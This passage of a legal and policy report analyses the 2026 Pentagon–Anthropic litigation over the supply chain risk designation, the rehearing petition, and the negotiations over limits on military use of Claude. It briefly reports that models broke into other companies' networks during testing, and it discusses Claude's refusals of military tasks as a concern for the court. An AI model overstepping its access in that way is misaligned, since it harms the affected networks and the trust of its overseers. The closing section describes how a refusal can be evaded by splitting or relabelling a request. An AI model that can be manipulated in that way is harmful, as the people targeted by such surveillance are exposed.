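- The civilian agencies covered by Lin's injunction may use Claude, though nothing obliges them to. They may not carry out the presidential directive.
- Defense contractors may do business with Anthropic outside their work for the Pentagon.

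The September ruling may have opened another route for the administration. Any agency head can use the 2018 law, so a civilian department could try to exclude Anthropic with its own written determination. The department would have to explain why using Claude in its systems endangers national security, which would be difficult for an agency with no security role. If the exclusion were really a way to carry out the presidential directive, it might also violate Lin's injunction. No court has decided whether she could enforce the injunction against an exclusion that only the D.C. Circuit may review.

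### A contractor with military and commercial customers

Take an imaginary company that makes radar for the Pentagon, for NASA and for commercial airports, and uses Claude throughout its business.

| How the company uses Claude | Position after 25 September |
|---|---|
| Engineers write software for a military radar under a Pentagon contract | Prohibited. The Pentagon's deadline for removal was 29 September, and only its chief information officer can grant an exemption |
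| A chatbot answers questions from airports | Allowed. Lin set aside Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings |
| Engineers analyze test data for NASA | Allowed, unless NASA has its own lawful reason to refuse |
| An accounting program that runs on Claude handles all invoices, including the Pentagon's | Unclear |
| Engineers reuse code that Claude wrote for the airport radar in the military version | Unclear |

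The second designation blocks the use of Anthropic's models on defense contracts, MeriTalk reported in April, and the first three cases follow from that scope. The company can therefore keep its airport chatbot even though the same legal entity also builds military radar.

The accounting program is harder to classify because it supports the whole business. The 2018 law lets the Pentagon bar subcontracts that use an excluded supplier "to perform work for the agency". An invoice is arguably part of that work, but it has little to do with how a radar functions. The company would need to check the wording of its contract or ask the Pentagon official who manages the contract.

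The reused code raises a different problem because Claude is no longer running when the Pentagon receives the radar. Lin's order mentions that contractors supply products "created using Anthropic's technology to various degrees". The majority's theory concerned a model that might refuse a task, which finished code cannot do. But a cautious official could still ask contractors to remove the code.

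If the company is a subcontractor, the larger firm that hired it may impose stricter rules. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned in March that such instructions could come from these larger firms as well as from the government, and advised contractors to check their contracts for supply chain risk clauses.

The company might decide that separating its military and commercial uses of Claude costs more than buying another model. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Contractors can lawfully stop, but if many did, Hegseth would get much of what he had demanded in his unlawful ban.

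The Pentagon is not allowed to force that choice by denying the company contracts because of its airport chatbot, since that would put into effect the ban that Lin set aside. But the company might never learn why it lost a contract, and it might hesitate to sue a customer it depends on.

### Reactions

The ruling gave Michael the result he wanted in the case he considered more important. The Pentagon and the White House did not immediately respond to requests for comment, Reuters reported. Anthropic said it respectfully disagreed, remained confident in its position and was considering its options, including review by the full court.

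Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, reported that the designation would remain in place indefinitely and that both rulings could face years of appeals.

Supporters of the Pentagon welcomed the decision as common sense about suppliers. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, summarized it as confirming that the military need not rely on an AI company whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. That is true, and neither Anthropic nor Lin had disputed it. The disagreement was over whether the Pentagon could also call the company a security risk and keep it out of other firms' military work.

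Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief for the Pentagon, had made a more detailed argument a month earlier in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). Responding to the August ruling, he agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review simply by invoking national security. But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Katsas later reasoned in much the same way.

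The trade group CCIA expressed the technology industry's concern on the day of the ruling (Jones, 2026). A week later, its litigation center argued that the majority had greatly widened what can count as a supply chain risk. In CCIA's view, Congress wrote the 2018 law to protect against malicious foreign spying, and the court had turned it into a possible means of coercing American suppliers. CCIA also said the decision weakened companies' freedom to set their own contract terms and would make working with the military more uncertain.

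CCIA is right about the definition, although its criticism is what one would expect from a group that represents suppliers and had sided with Anthropic in the case, as had TechNet and other trade associations (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). Many ordinary products have deliberate limits. A mapping program might block certain searches, or a cloud service might suspend customers who break its rules. Under the majority's meanings of "manipulate" and "deny", those limits could count as a supply chain risk even if the seller disclosed them from the start.

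An agency would still have to find that an exclusion was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available. The majority also had evidence specific to Anthropic, including Claude's past refusals and the dispute over the operation abroad, so the Pentagon could not exclude every seller of restricted software just by citing this case. But the judges accepted fairly thin evidence on the operation and did not require Hegseth to examine alternatives in detail. A supplier negotiating with the Pentagon therefore cannot be confident that these conditions would protect it.

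Only the D.C. Circuit hears these cases, so no other appeals court can adopt a narrower reading. A company that wants to sell restricted software to the Pentagon has to account for the majority's definition unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it.

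## Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court

On 13 October 2026 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the September ruling. The court had not decided by 20 November, and there was no sign of a decision by early December. The second designation remains in force, so contractors still cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

### How a case reaches the full court

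Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court (en banc). The three judges are unlikely to change the result, because two of them have already ruled for the Pentagon. The full court votes on whether to rehear the case only if one of its judges asks for a vote. Otherwise, the court denies the petition. Granting a rehearing en banc requires a majority of the active judges taking part. The D.C. Circuit has 11 seats for active judges, so Anthropic needs six votes if every seat is filled and no judge steps aside.

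Federal court rules treat these rehearings as exceptional. The losing side must show that the panel's decision conflicts with a ruling of the Supreme Court, the same appeals court or another appeals court, or that the case raises a question of exceptional importance. Anthropic claims both a conflict with precedent and exceptional importance, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also points to the conflict with Lin's August ruling, which helps it less because disagreement with a trial court is not one of the listed grounds.

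Anthropic should find it easier to show that the case is important. When the panel refused a stay in April, it wrote that the case raised difficult questions about "what counts as a supply-chain risk" and what kind of urgency justifies a shortened procedure, NTD reported in *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The law firm Jones Walker noted that the judges had found "no judicial precedent shedding much light" on the case.

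The government can respond to the petition only if the court asks it to, and the court ordinarily does not grant a rehearing without first requesting a response. Such a request would therefore suggest that at least some judges were interested. It is unclear whether the court has made one. The Pentagon told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation.

### Why the designation stays in force

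A petition for rehearing delays the mandate, so the September ruling has not formally taken effect. If the court denies the petition, it ordinarily issues the mandate seven days later.

The delay does not help Anthropic, because holding back the mandate does not suspend the exclusion. The exclusion comes from the determination Hegseth signed on 3 March, which took effect immediately, and the panel's September ruling only rejected the company's challenge. If Anthropic had won, the delay would have helped the Pentagon by keeping the exclusion in force while the government asked for a rehearing.

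Anthropic could ask the full court to suspend the exclusion, but it would then face an objection that the panel left undecided in April. According to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, the Justice Department had argued that the 2018 law gives the court no power to issue a stay because it does not expressly mention one.

The facts would also be different in a new request for a stay. In April the judges worried that a stay would force the Pentagon to prolong its dealings with Anthropic during a war. If the Pentagon has now replaced Claude, it has far fewer dealings to prolong, but Anthropic would also gain less from a stay. A stay would let contractors use Claude in Pentagon work again if their contracts allowed it, without requiring the Pentagon to buy anything.

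### The reach of the statute

Anthropic first argues that the majority gave Hegseth and other officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors by letting them exclude a company without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It warns that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

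The majority's best answer is that the law's wording does not clearly require a bad motive. "Unchecked" is also an exaggeration, because an official must still justify the exclusion in writing and the supplier can challenge it in court.

How much these conditions protect a supplier depends on how strictly judges apply them. Bloomberg Government reported that Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer in the Washington case, said at the May hearing that Hegseth had a legal duty to look for less intrusive measures and that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude. The majority rejected this argument in its "clean break" reasoning.

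Anthropic can point to a later presidential memo as an example of an alternative to the ban. In June, Trump required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). That rule addresses much of what Michael had feared without excluding anyone. But Hegseth signed his determination three months before the memo. The rule also would not make Claude perform tasks that Anthropic had trained it to refuse, and such refusals were the majority's main concern.

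Another difficulty for the Pentagon is that judges normally uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave when it acted. Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party" in his memorandum, but the majority upheld the exclusion by reading the law in a way that makes hostility irrelevant. The government can reply that Michael also wrote about an "operational veto" and the dispute over the operation abroad. Those reasons do not depend on the supplier being hostile, so this objection alone probably would not defeat the designation.

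In April the panel asked the parties to explain whether Anthropic can affect its models before or after it delivers them, and the parties now mostly agree on the answer. Their remaining disagreement is largely about what "manipulate" means, which is a legal question and so better suited to the full court than a dispute over evidence.

### Frazier's argument from the law's history

Two days after Anthropic filed its petition, Frazier (2026) argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, published on Lawfare, that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words describe different threats. He would look at hearings, committee reports and speeches in Congress to understand what lawmakers meant.

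Judges use legislative history less than they once did. Frazier recalls that Justice Elena Kagan compared citing it to "putting extra icing on a cake already frosted". He accepts that it cannot decide a case alone, but notes that Supreme Court justices of different persuasions have recently looked beyond the text of a law.

The circumstances in which Congress passed the law support him. In the year or so before December 2018, Congress had barred federal agencies from using antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, and equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Lawmakers feared that foreign governments could use such products to spy on the United States or disrupt its systems. An American company that openly refuses a contract term is very different from those suppliers.

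But a law can reach beyond the problem that led Congress to pass it. The Supreme Court said so in *Oncale* (1998), when it applied a ban on sex discrimination to a kind of harassment that was not Congress's main concern. Section 3252 already referred to an "adversary" when Congress chose the broader phrase "any person" in 2018, so the majority can fairly treat that choice as deliberate.

Legislative history therefore helps Anthropic more on what a supplier must do than on who the supplier may be. Henderson used it that way in her dissent, which does not depend on ignoring the words "any person". Frazier's argument would be most useful to a judge who already finds the wording ambiguous, because one who considers the dictionary meaning clear would have little reason to consult the history.

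### The missing notice

The 2018 law normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion. The petition's second argument is that Hegseth avoided both by citing an urgent interest "in a single conclusory sentence", and that the majority was wrong to call any error harmless.

According to a brief by Anthropic (2026), the Pentagon notified the company on 4 March but did not send it Hegseth's determination until 19 March. Anthropic had to file its lawsuit and its emergency request for a stay before seeing the document it was challenging. The D.C. Circuit noted in its September opinion that the law allows an urgent delay only "temporarily".

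The majority relied on Hegseth's June refusal to reconsider the designation. But Anthropic told the court that same month that it had not formally requested reconsideration. It said its letter of 17 April had asked the Pentagon to withdraw the designation and had pointed to evidence already before the court, according to MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal* (2026).

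This distinction gives Anthropic some basis to argue that it never received the procedure Congress required. But the distinction is slight, since Hegseth received the company's evidence and refused to change his mind. Anthropic also had a reason to play down the letter in June, because it wanted the judges to decide the case without waiting for the Pentagon.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had told the panel that the exclusion was unlawful if the Pentagon had missed any step the law requires, including consultation within the agency and notification of Congress. The majority applied the usual rule that courts reviewing federal agencies excuse harmless errors, but the full court could apply it less generously.

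### Due process

Anthropic separately argues, on constitutional grounds, that the D.C. Circuit's precedents require the government to give notice and a chance to respond before making a national security designation, unless it shows a particular need to skip them. Anthropic writes that the September ruling leaves it with "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations."

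The best-known precedent is *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001). The State Department had designated two Iranian opposition groups as terrorist organizations without telling them beforehand. The D.C. Circuit held that the groups should have had notice and a chance to answer the unclassified evidence. It left open the possibility that the department could wait to give notice until after a designation if it proved this was necessary.

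The majority accepted that the Pentagon had such a need. The government could also argue that Hegseth had in effect warned Anthropic when he threatened the designation in his February ultimatum.

But Anthropic learned from the ultimatum only what it had to sign, not that Michael would accuse it of being able to interfere with Claude during an operation. Anthropic could have rebutted that accusation with technical evidence. The lack of notice makes due process one of the company's better arguments, although a win might bring it little at first. In the 2001 case, the court left the designations in force while the State Department heard the two groups.

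### The First Amendment

Finally, Anthropic argues that the majority overlooked evidence of retaliation in the Pentagon's own words. It quotes Hegseth's post of 27 February, including his phrase "defective altruism". The phrase is a play on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Anthropic also cites Lin's finding that the first designation was retaliation.

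The majority instead saw a dispute over a contract term. A remark by Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, fits that account because it concerns access rather than the company's opinions. After the panel refused a stay in April, he wrote that the military "needs full access to Anthropic's models", according to MeriTalk. The remark is also awkward for the government, because he was demanding full access to a product that the Pentagon has formally called a security risk.

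The full court may be less interested in this argument than in the statute's scope. Judges seldom grant a rehearing just to weigh the same posts and memoranda again. Anthropic would do better to present the argument as a general question about how far a court may discount what an official publicly says about his reasons. The judges could also avoid the issue, as Henderson did, by deciding that the 2018 law does not cover Anthropic's conduct.

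### Outside support

Anthropic cites the 15 outside briefs on its side as evidence of the case's importance. The briefs, written for the three judges before the September ruling, come from people and groups that often disagree with one another. The D.C. Circuit docket lists the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein and Leon Panetta, who was defense secretary under President Obama. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, joined the Foundation for American Innovation's brief.

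Only Joel Thayer's brief supported the Pentagon. The imbalance is weak evidence of how the judges will vote, but the range of Anthropic's supporters makes it harder to dismiss the case as a dispute between one company and one customer.

### The chances of a rehearing

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court is likely to take the case. He bases this forecast on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive branch.

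A separate check of well-known cases from the same period gives the pattern some support:

| Case | The panel's decision for the executive | What the full court did | Similarity to Anthropic's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Committee on the Judiciary v. McGahn* (2020) | The House could not sue to enforce a subpoena against a former White House counsel | Reversed, 7–2 | Low: a dispute between Congress and the president |
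| *In re Flynn* (2020) | A trial judge had to drop a prosecution, as the Justice Department wanted | Reversed, 8–2 | Low, although Rao wrote the panel's opinion |
| *Al-Hela v. Biden* (2023) | Due process did not protect a foreign detainee at Guantánamo Bay | Set aside that holding but still rejected the detainee's due process claims | Fairly high: national security and fair procedure, and Rao wrote the panel's opinion |
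| *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* and *Climate United Fund v. Citibank* (2025) | Lifted orders that had blocked mass layoffs at a consumer agency and the cancellation of climate grants | Agreed in December 2025 to rehear both | Mixed: Katsas and Rao formed both majorities, but neither case involved the military |

The two cases from 2025 matter most for a forecast, because the full court agreed to review decisions by the same two judges. Democratic presidents had appointed seven of the 11 judges who were active at the time. Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed, has already written in Anthropic's favor, so a vote for the company need not follow party lines.

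None of these cases matches Anthropic's closely. The judges were protecting the powers of Congress in *McGahn* and of a trial judge in *Flynn*, and had no reason to worry about interfering with a war. *Al-Hela* is closer, but there the full court rejected the panel's broad reasoning and the detainee's due process claims still failed. Anthropic could lose in a similar way if the judges rejected the definition of "manipulate" but thought the Pentagon had enough evidence under a narrower one.

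The full court's past reversals also don't indicate how often it declines to intervene. In May 2025 it left in place one part of a panel's order favoring the administration in a case about the broadcaster Voice of America, and gave no explanation at the time, according to Lawfare. A challenger can also suffer much of the harm before the full court has finished with a case. The administration fired 600 of the broadcaster's contractors during the Voice of America dispute.

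Anthropic has a better chance than an ordinary petitioner because the panel split, the law is new and only this court can interpret it. Still, Morse's forecast of "likely" is confident given that it rests on three cases. Some judges who dislike the majority's definition might prefer to wait for a case that does not involve weapons or an active war.

### What a grant or a denial would change

If the full court grants the petition, it will ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment and ask for new briefs and another hearing. The exclusion would continue unless the court also suspended it. The panel took more than six months to decide even with a shortened schedule, so a rehearing could easily last well into 2027.

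What Anthropic would gain from winning depends on which argument the court accepted:

| Ground for a win | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| The statute does not cover open contract limits | The second designation falls, and the Pentagon needs evidence of subversive conduct to make a new one under the same law |
| The Pentagon did not properly consider milder measures | The Pentagon can reconsider and try to justify a full exclusion |
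| The Pentagon should have heard Anthropic first | The Pentagon can hold that hearing and decide again, perhaps with the exclusion still in force |
| The exclusion was retaliation | The designation falls, and the Pentagon would have to defend any new one against the same suspicion |

A win on the statute would therefore be the most useful outcome for other suppliers, since it would protect any company that enforces its limits openly. In all four cases, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy Claude.

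A denial would leave contractors' situation unchanged. The majority's definition would continue to bind later panels of the D.C. Circuit, and the government's paused appeal in the Ninth Circuit would resume once the Washington case ended. Judges who disagreed with the denial could publish their reasons, which might help Anthropic in its next step.

After a denial of rehearing, Anthropic could petition the Supreme Court, normally within 90 days. Four of the nine justices must vote to hear a case. They often wait until appeals courts disagree about a law, but no such disagreement can develop over the 2018 law because only the D.C. Circuit reviews exclusions under it. Anthropic would have to persuade the justices that the question is too important to leave to that court. A Ninth Circuit decision that Hegseth's determination was retaliation could create a conflict between the two courts over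 the First Amendment, though not over the 2018 law.

If the justices declined, the September ruling would stand, but their refusal would not mean they agreed with it. If Anthropic won before the full court, the government could go to the Supreme Court and ask for a stay in the meantime.

### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned share offering on 26 October, two weeks after it asked for the rehearing. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the prospectus warned the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts.

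In a version of the prospectus that Reuters had seen earlier that month, Anthropic said it might suffer "material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the presidential directive and the designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic also said it had disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer because of the June export controls, and warned that similar restrictions could return.

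The company reported revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion*. It is unclear whether the prospectus estimates losses from the designation. The best available estimate is still the one Anthropic's chief financial officer gave Lin in March, which covered all the government's measures together.

Anthropic gave that estimate in March, when it had to convince a judge that it would suffer serious harm without an injunction. In the prospectus, it had to warn investors about things that may go wrong, because a company selling shares can be sued for leaving out an important risk. The word "might" in the prospectus does not establish that the losses have happened, though the growth in revenue does not rule them out.

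Anthropic also told investors that its views on AI safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement or worse treatment in government contracts. It did not name Trump, who had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company said it expected to keep speaking about AI policy and supporting political groups. A retaliation claim does not require proof that the speaker fell silent, though the government could cite these plans as evidence that the designation has not silenced Anthropic.

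## Negotiation over limits on military use of Claude

There is no public evidence that Anthropic and the Pentagon have resumed talks about the two restrictions since 27 August 2026. Any new talks would probably start from the positions of early March, when Anthropic had given up its other limits on military use and Michael thought an agreement was close.

### Contacts since the August ruling

Michael has given no sign of wanting a deal. On 3 September he insisted that the designation still applied, Curi reported. A week later he told reporters that moving away from Anthropic had "been great", according to Vincent.

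Other remarks since August sound friendlier, but they did not concern contract terms with the Pentagon. Anthropic's offer to work productively with the government was general, and Lutnick's statement of trust followed a settlement over export controls. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos is the most relevant to those terms, because the agency is part of the Pentagon. It is unclear whether the agency accepted the two restrictions that Hegseth had refused.

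The two sides could also be talking privately, as they did in March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close". Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei wrote publicly the next day of "productive conversations" over the previous several days, and that Michael then posted that there was "no active" negotiation. Both statements could be true if the talks had just collapsed. Outsiders could not have known on 4 March how close the two sides were, so the silence since August is only moderate evidence that no talks are taking place.

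Three weeks later, people on both sides still thought an agreement was possible, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Some officials wanted Claude for combat and cyber defense, and people at Anthropic or advising Amodei were pushing him and the Pentagon to revive the talks quietly. Since then the Pentagon has moved most or all of its work to other models and won in the D.C. Circuit, so it has less reason to compromise.

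### What the emails show

A court filing made the emails between Amodei and Michael public late on 30 June. The negotiation had begun in late 2025 and stalled in December, partly because Amodei was ill, according to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026). Michael wrote to Amodei on 14 January to restart it.

A month later, the two sides were arguing about wording. Amodei wrote in a 15 February email that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026). Constantin found that Amodei's position on the two restrictions did not change during the exchange.

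Anthropic had given up many of its restrictions by then. In a *Ruthless* podcast interview transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), Michael said he had found 25 pages of restrictions in the older terms, including bans on using Claude for battlefield management and missile defense. Anthropic later agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of its October petition. Some of Michael's most striking examples therefore concern limits that Anthropic was no longer asking for.

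Anthropic also offered narrow exceptions during the talks, by Michael's own account. This left the two sides roughly here in early March:

| Issue | Anthropic | The Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Most military uses, including intelligence analysis and planning | Allowed | Allowed |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Banned by contract, even where the law might permit it | Limited only by law |
| Lethal autonomous warfare | Banned by contract while Claude is too unreliable for it | Allowed where law and Pentagon policy permit |
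| Emergencies the contract did not foresee | Exceptions for particular uses | No need to ask the supplier |

Michael's "very close" email is hard to reconcile with the last three rows if the parties disagreed about the substance. It makes more sense if they were looking for wording both could accept, such as permission for all lawful uses followed by a statement that certain uses are not covered. The Pentagon had added similar language to OpenAI's contract two days earlier. However, Hegseth had already signed the designation on 3 March, and Axios reported that his bottom line remained "all lawful uses", so Michael may have been close to a text that Hegseth would not have approved.

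### Reliability and autonomous weapons

Anthropic does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. In the February statement, which PC Gamer quoted, Amodei wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

There is good evidence for his concern. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' computer networks during testing. A model that misjudges what it may attack in a test could make the same kind of mistake with a weapon. The government's argument in court also helps Anthropic. Harlow told Lin that a model is too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect like a rifle, which is a reason to have a person decide whether a weapon fires.

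But this leaves open who should decide when a model is reliable enough. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons before use. The military knows the intended task better than Anthropic does, and a model that is unfit to choose targets in a city might be adequate for a much narrower job. Models also improve quickly, so a permanent ban could outlast the weakness that justified it.

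Michael's two main examples involve defense. In one, a swarm of drones attacks a base where a thousand soldiers are asleep, and AI has to tell real drones from decoys and aim a laser. Michael said Anthropic told him it could probably work on that. In the other, a Chinese hypersonic missile leaves two minutes to respond. According to Michael, Anthropic's answer was to call the company, and Anthropic later denied this. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that the missile question came up in early December 2025 and that Amodei's answer outraged Michael.

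If Amodei did say that, it was a bad answer, since nobody can negotiate an exception in two minutes. But the examples are a better argument for a standing exception for missile and drone defense than for dropping the whole restriction. Shooting down a missile does not require a machine to choose people to kill. Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction by exempting from its senior review some supervised systems that defend bases and ships. A language model probably would not do this job well either. Missile defense systems such as Patriot can already fire automatically, using software built for the purpose.

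The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* reports that Michael rejected exceptions because he could not predict everything the military might do with AI "for the next 20 years". Anthropic's agreement was for two years, after which the Pentagon could have renegotiated or left, so his objection is weaker than it would be against a 20-year contract. Still, a war can create an unexpected need within two years that a list of exceptions would not cover.

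### Whether surveillance law is out of date

Anthropic's argument about surveillance depends on what AI can do with information the government may already obtain. A person's location, finances and searches may reveal little separately, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of that person's life, and do this for millions of people. Amodei has said that the law "has not yet caught up" with this, as Fortune (2026) reported.

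Purchased data is the clearest gap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But data brokers sell similar records. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought such data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant. The House passed a bill to restrict these purchases in 2024, but the Senate never passed it.

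The Pentagon responds that mass domestic surveillance is already illegal and that it has no plans to conduct any. OpenAI said the department had made this clear in their talks. If so, the restriction would barely limit the military, and the Pentagon must object mainly to a supplier writing the rule. But "mass surveillance" has no settled legal definition, so the Pentagon could sincerely promise not to conduct any and still regard analyzing purchased records as ordinary intelligence work.

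The same vagueness is a problem for Anthropic. In its March complaint, the company described the prohibited use as "surveillance of Americans en masse", a phrase that does not specify how many people an analyst could monitor, or what kinds of data they could use, without violating the limit. A Lawfare writer who supported the lawsuit and called the government's action "a gross abuse" still advised Anthropic to refine its red lines. A Pentagon lawyer could reasonably want a clearer rule before signing.

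Other critics consider the restrictions too weak. Four organizations told the court that the more urgent harm comes from uses Anthropic permits, according to Abolitionist Law Center (2026). Maddy Batt of Tech Justice Law said the limits allow mass surveillance of non-citizens in the United States, and mass civilian deaths in war as long as the weapon is not fully autonomous. She is right about what the two restrictions cover. Anthropic never presented them as a complete set of rules for warfare, but a deal that preserved both would still allow these uses.

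### Who should have the final say

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Michael argued throughout that the government, not individual companies, should make the final decision on how the military uses AI. On the podcast, he compared Claude to an aircraft, saying that Boeing does not tell the Pentagon where it may fly its planes.

This argument is strong because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. CDR Salamander, a pseudonymous military blogger who helped plan operations in Afghanistan, also supports it with a practical example. Some allied governments sent troops there with orders not to fight or leave their bases, and planners had to work around each set of rules. A commander using software with restrictions from several suppliers could face the same problem.

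The comparison with Boeing is less convincing, and it conflicts with Harlow's argument in court that AI is unlike ordinary equipment. An aircraft maker tells the buyer what its product cannot safely do, and the Pentagon had asked AI companies for the same kind of advice. All four companies' July 2025 contracts required them to forecast the risks of their own models, according to documents The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Anthropic's warning that Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons fits that request, although a duty to give such advice does not include a right to forbid the use.

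Anthropic has no access to a model once it is deployed, so its restrictions would limit a mission only if the Pentagon honored the contract or if the company responded to a breach by withholding later versions.

The "all lawful uses" standard also does not specify who decides what is lawful. In practice Pentagon lawyers decide first, often in secret, and a court may never review the question. A letter that Senator Warner's office published in March criticized the "routine sidelining of military attorneys" in recent lethal operations in Latin America. It argued that the Pentagon's standard exposed American companies to legal uncertainty and reputational damage. If the military's internal legal checks are weak, existing law protects less than the Pentagon suggests.

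Less is at stake in the negotiation now that the Pentagon has moved to several suppliers. The military could use Claude for intelligence reports and another company's model for a weapon. It would have to track which model each system used, but it would not have to give up a lawful mission because one supplier objected.

### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI has published more of its contract than its competitors have of theirs. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the main clause, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", and the two limits that follow it.

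OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from using its system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". This is much weaker than Anthropic's ban, because the clause requires a person's approval only where those rules already do. The department's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has never been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. The published clause supports that reading by giving the directive's date, but does not state it outright.

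The surveillance terms are stronger. On 2 March, according to OpenAI, the parties added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including through personal information bought commercially. This covers the gap that worried Amodei, since agencies can often buy such data lawfully. The Pentagon therefore seems to have accepted a limit beyond existing law, which it had refused to do for Anthropic. The words "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" could still be disputed, for instance when a search for foreigners turns up Americans' data. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the company's services without a further change to the contract.

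OpenAI also relies on technical controls. It supplies its models only through the cloud and says autonomous weapons would need a copy of the model on the device. That makes sense for a drone that loses its radio link, but a connected weapon could receive instructions from a model in the cloud. OpenAI also runs its own safeguards, including classifiers (programs that detect prohibited requests), which it can update while the Pentagon is using the system.

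This gives OpenAI more continuing control over its product than Anthropic had over Claude. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might interfere with a model during an operation, which Anthropic could not do. Yet three days earlier the Pentagon had accepted an arrangement in which OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. The Pentagon may have restricted OpenAI's powers in a contract section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out before giving the document to The Intercept. The Pentagon may also trust OpenAI more because OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes".

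Much less is known about Google and xAI. Both agreed to lawful uses in general, and neither has published clauses comparable to OpenAI's. The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents it received about them. This is only weak evidence that their contracts lack one, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

OpenAI said it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to resolve the dispute with Anthropic. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. OpenAI's contract is therefore an obvious model for new talks, though Anthropic would have to accept far weaker limits on weapons than it wanted in February.

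### How three safeguards would handle the same request

A contract, a model's training and existing law can all limit what the military does with AI, in different ways. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* suggests a test case in which a Pentagon analyst with a large database of Americans' messages asks a model to give each person a "presumed loyalty" score. The post describes this as lawful today, but a court might disagree, depending on how the Pentagon got the messages and used the scores.

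| Safeguard | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A contractual ban on mass surveillance | The model may produce the scores, but the Pentagon has broken its contract | The supplier may never find out |
| A technical refusal | The model declines, or a filter blocks the request | The analyst can divide the task into harmless-looking steps |
| A promise to follow existing law | Pentagon lawyers decide whether the request is legal, and the analyst goes ahead if they approve | It adds nothing where the law has a gap |

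Anthropic relied on its contract to enforce its restrictions. It could not read what Pentagon users typed, so it depended on the military to comply or on someone to report a breach. According to The Intercept, Amodei could not say whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed schoolchildren in Iran. If Anthropic did discover a violation, it could sue or end the agreement, but the user would already have Claude's output.

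A model's refusal can prevent harm even if the supplier never finds out about the request. But a model cannot reliably tell unlawful requests from similar lawful ones. It might refuse to sort messages in an authorized counterterrorism case, then help with the loyalty scores if the analyst called them a marketing exercise.

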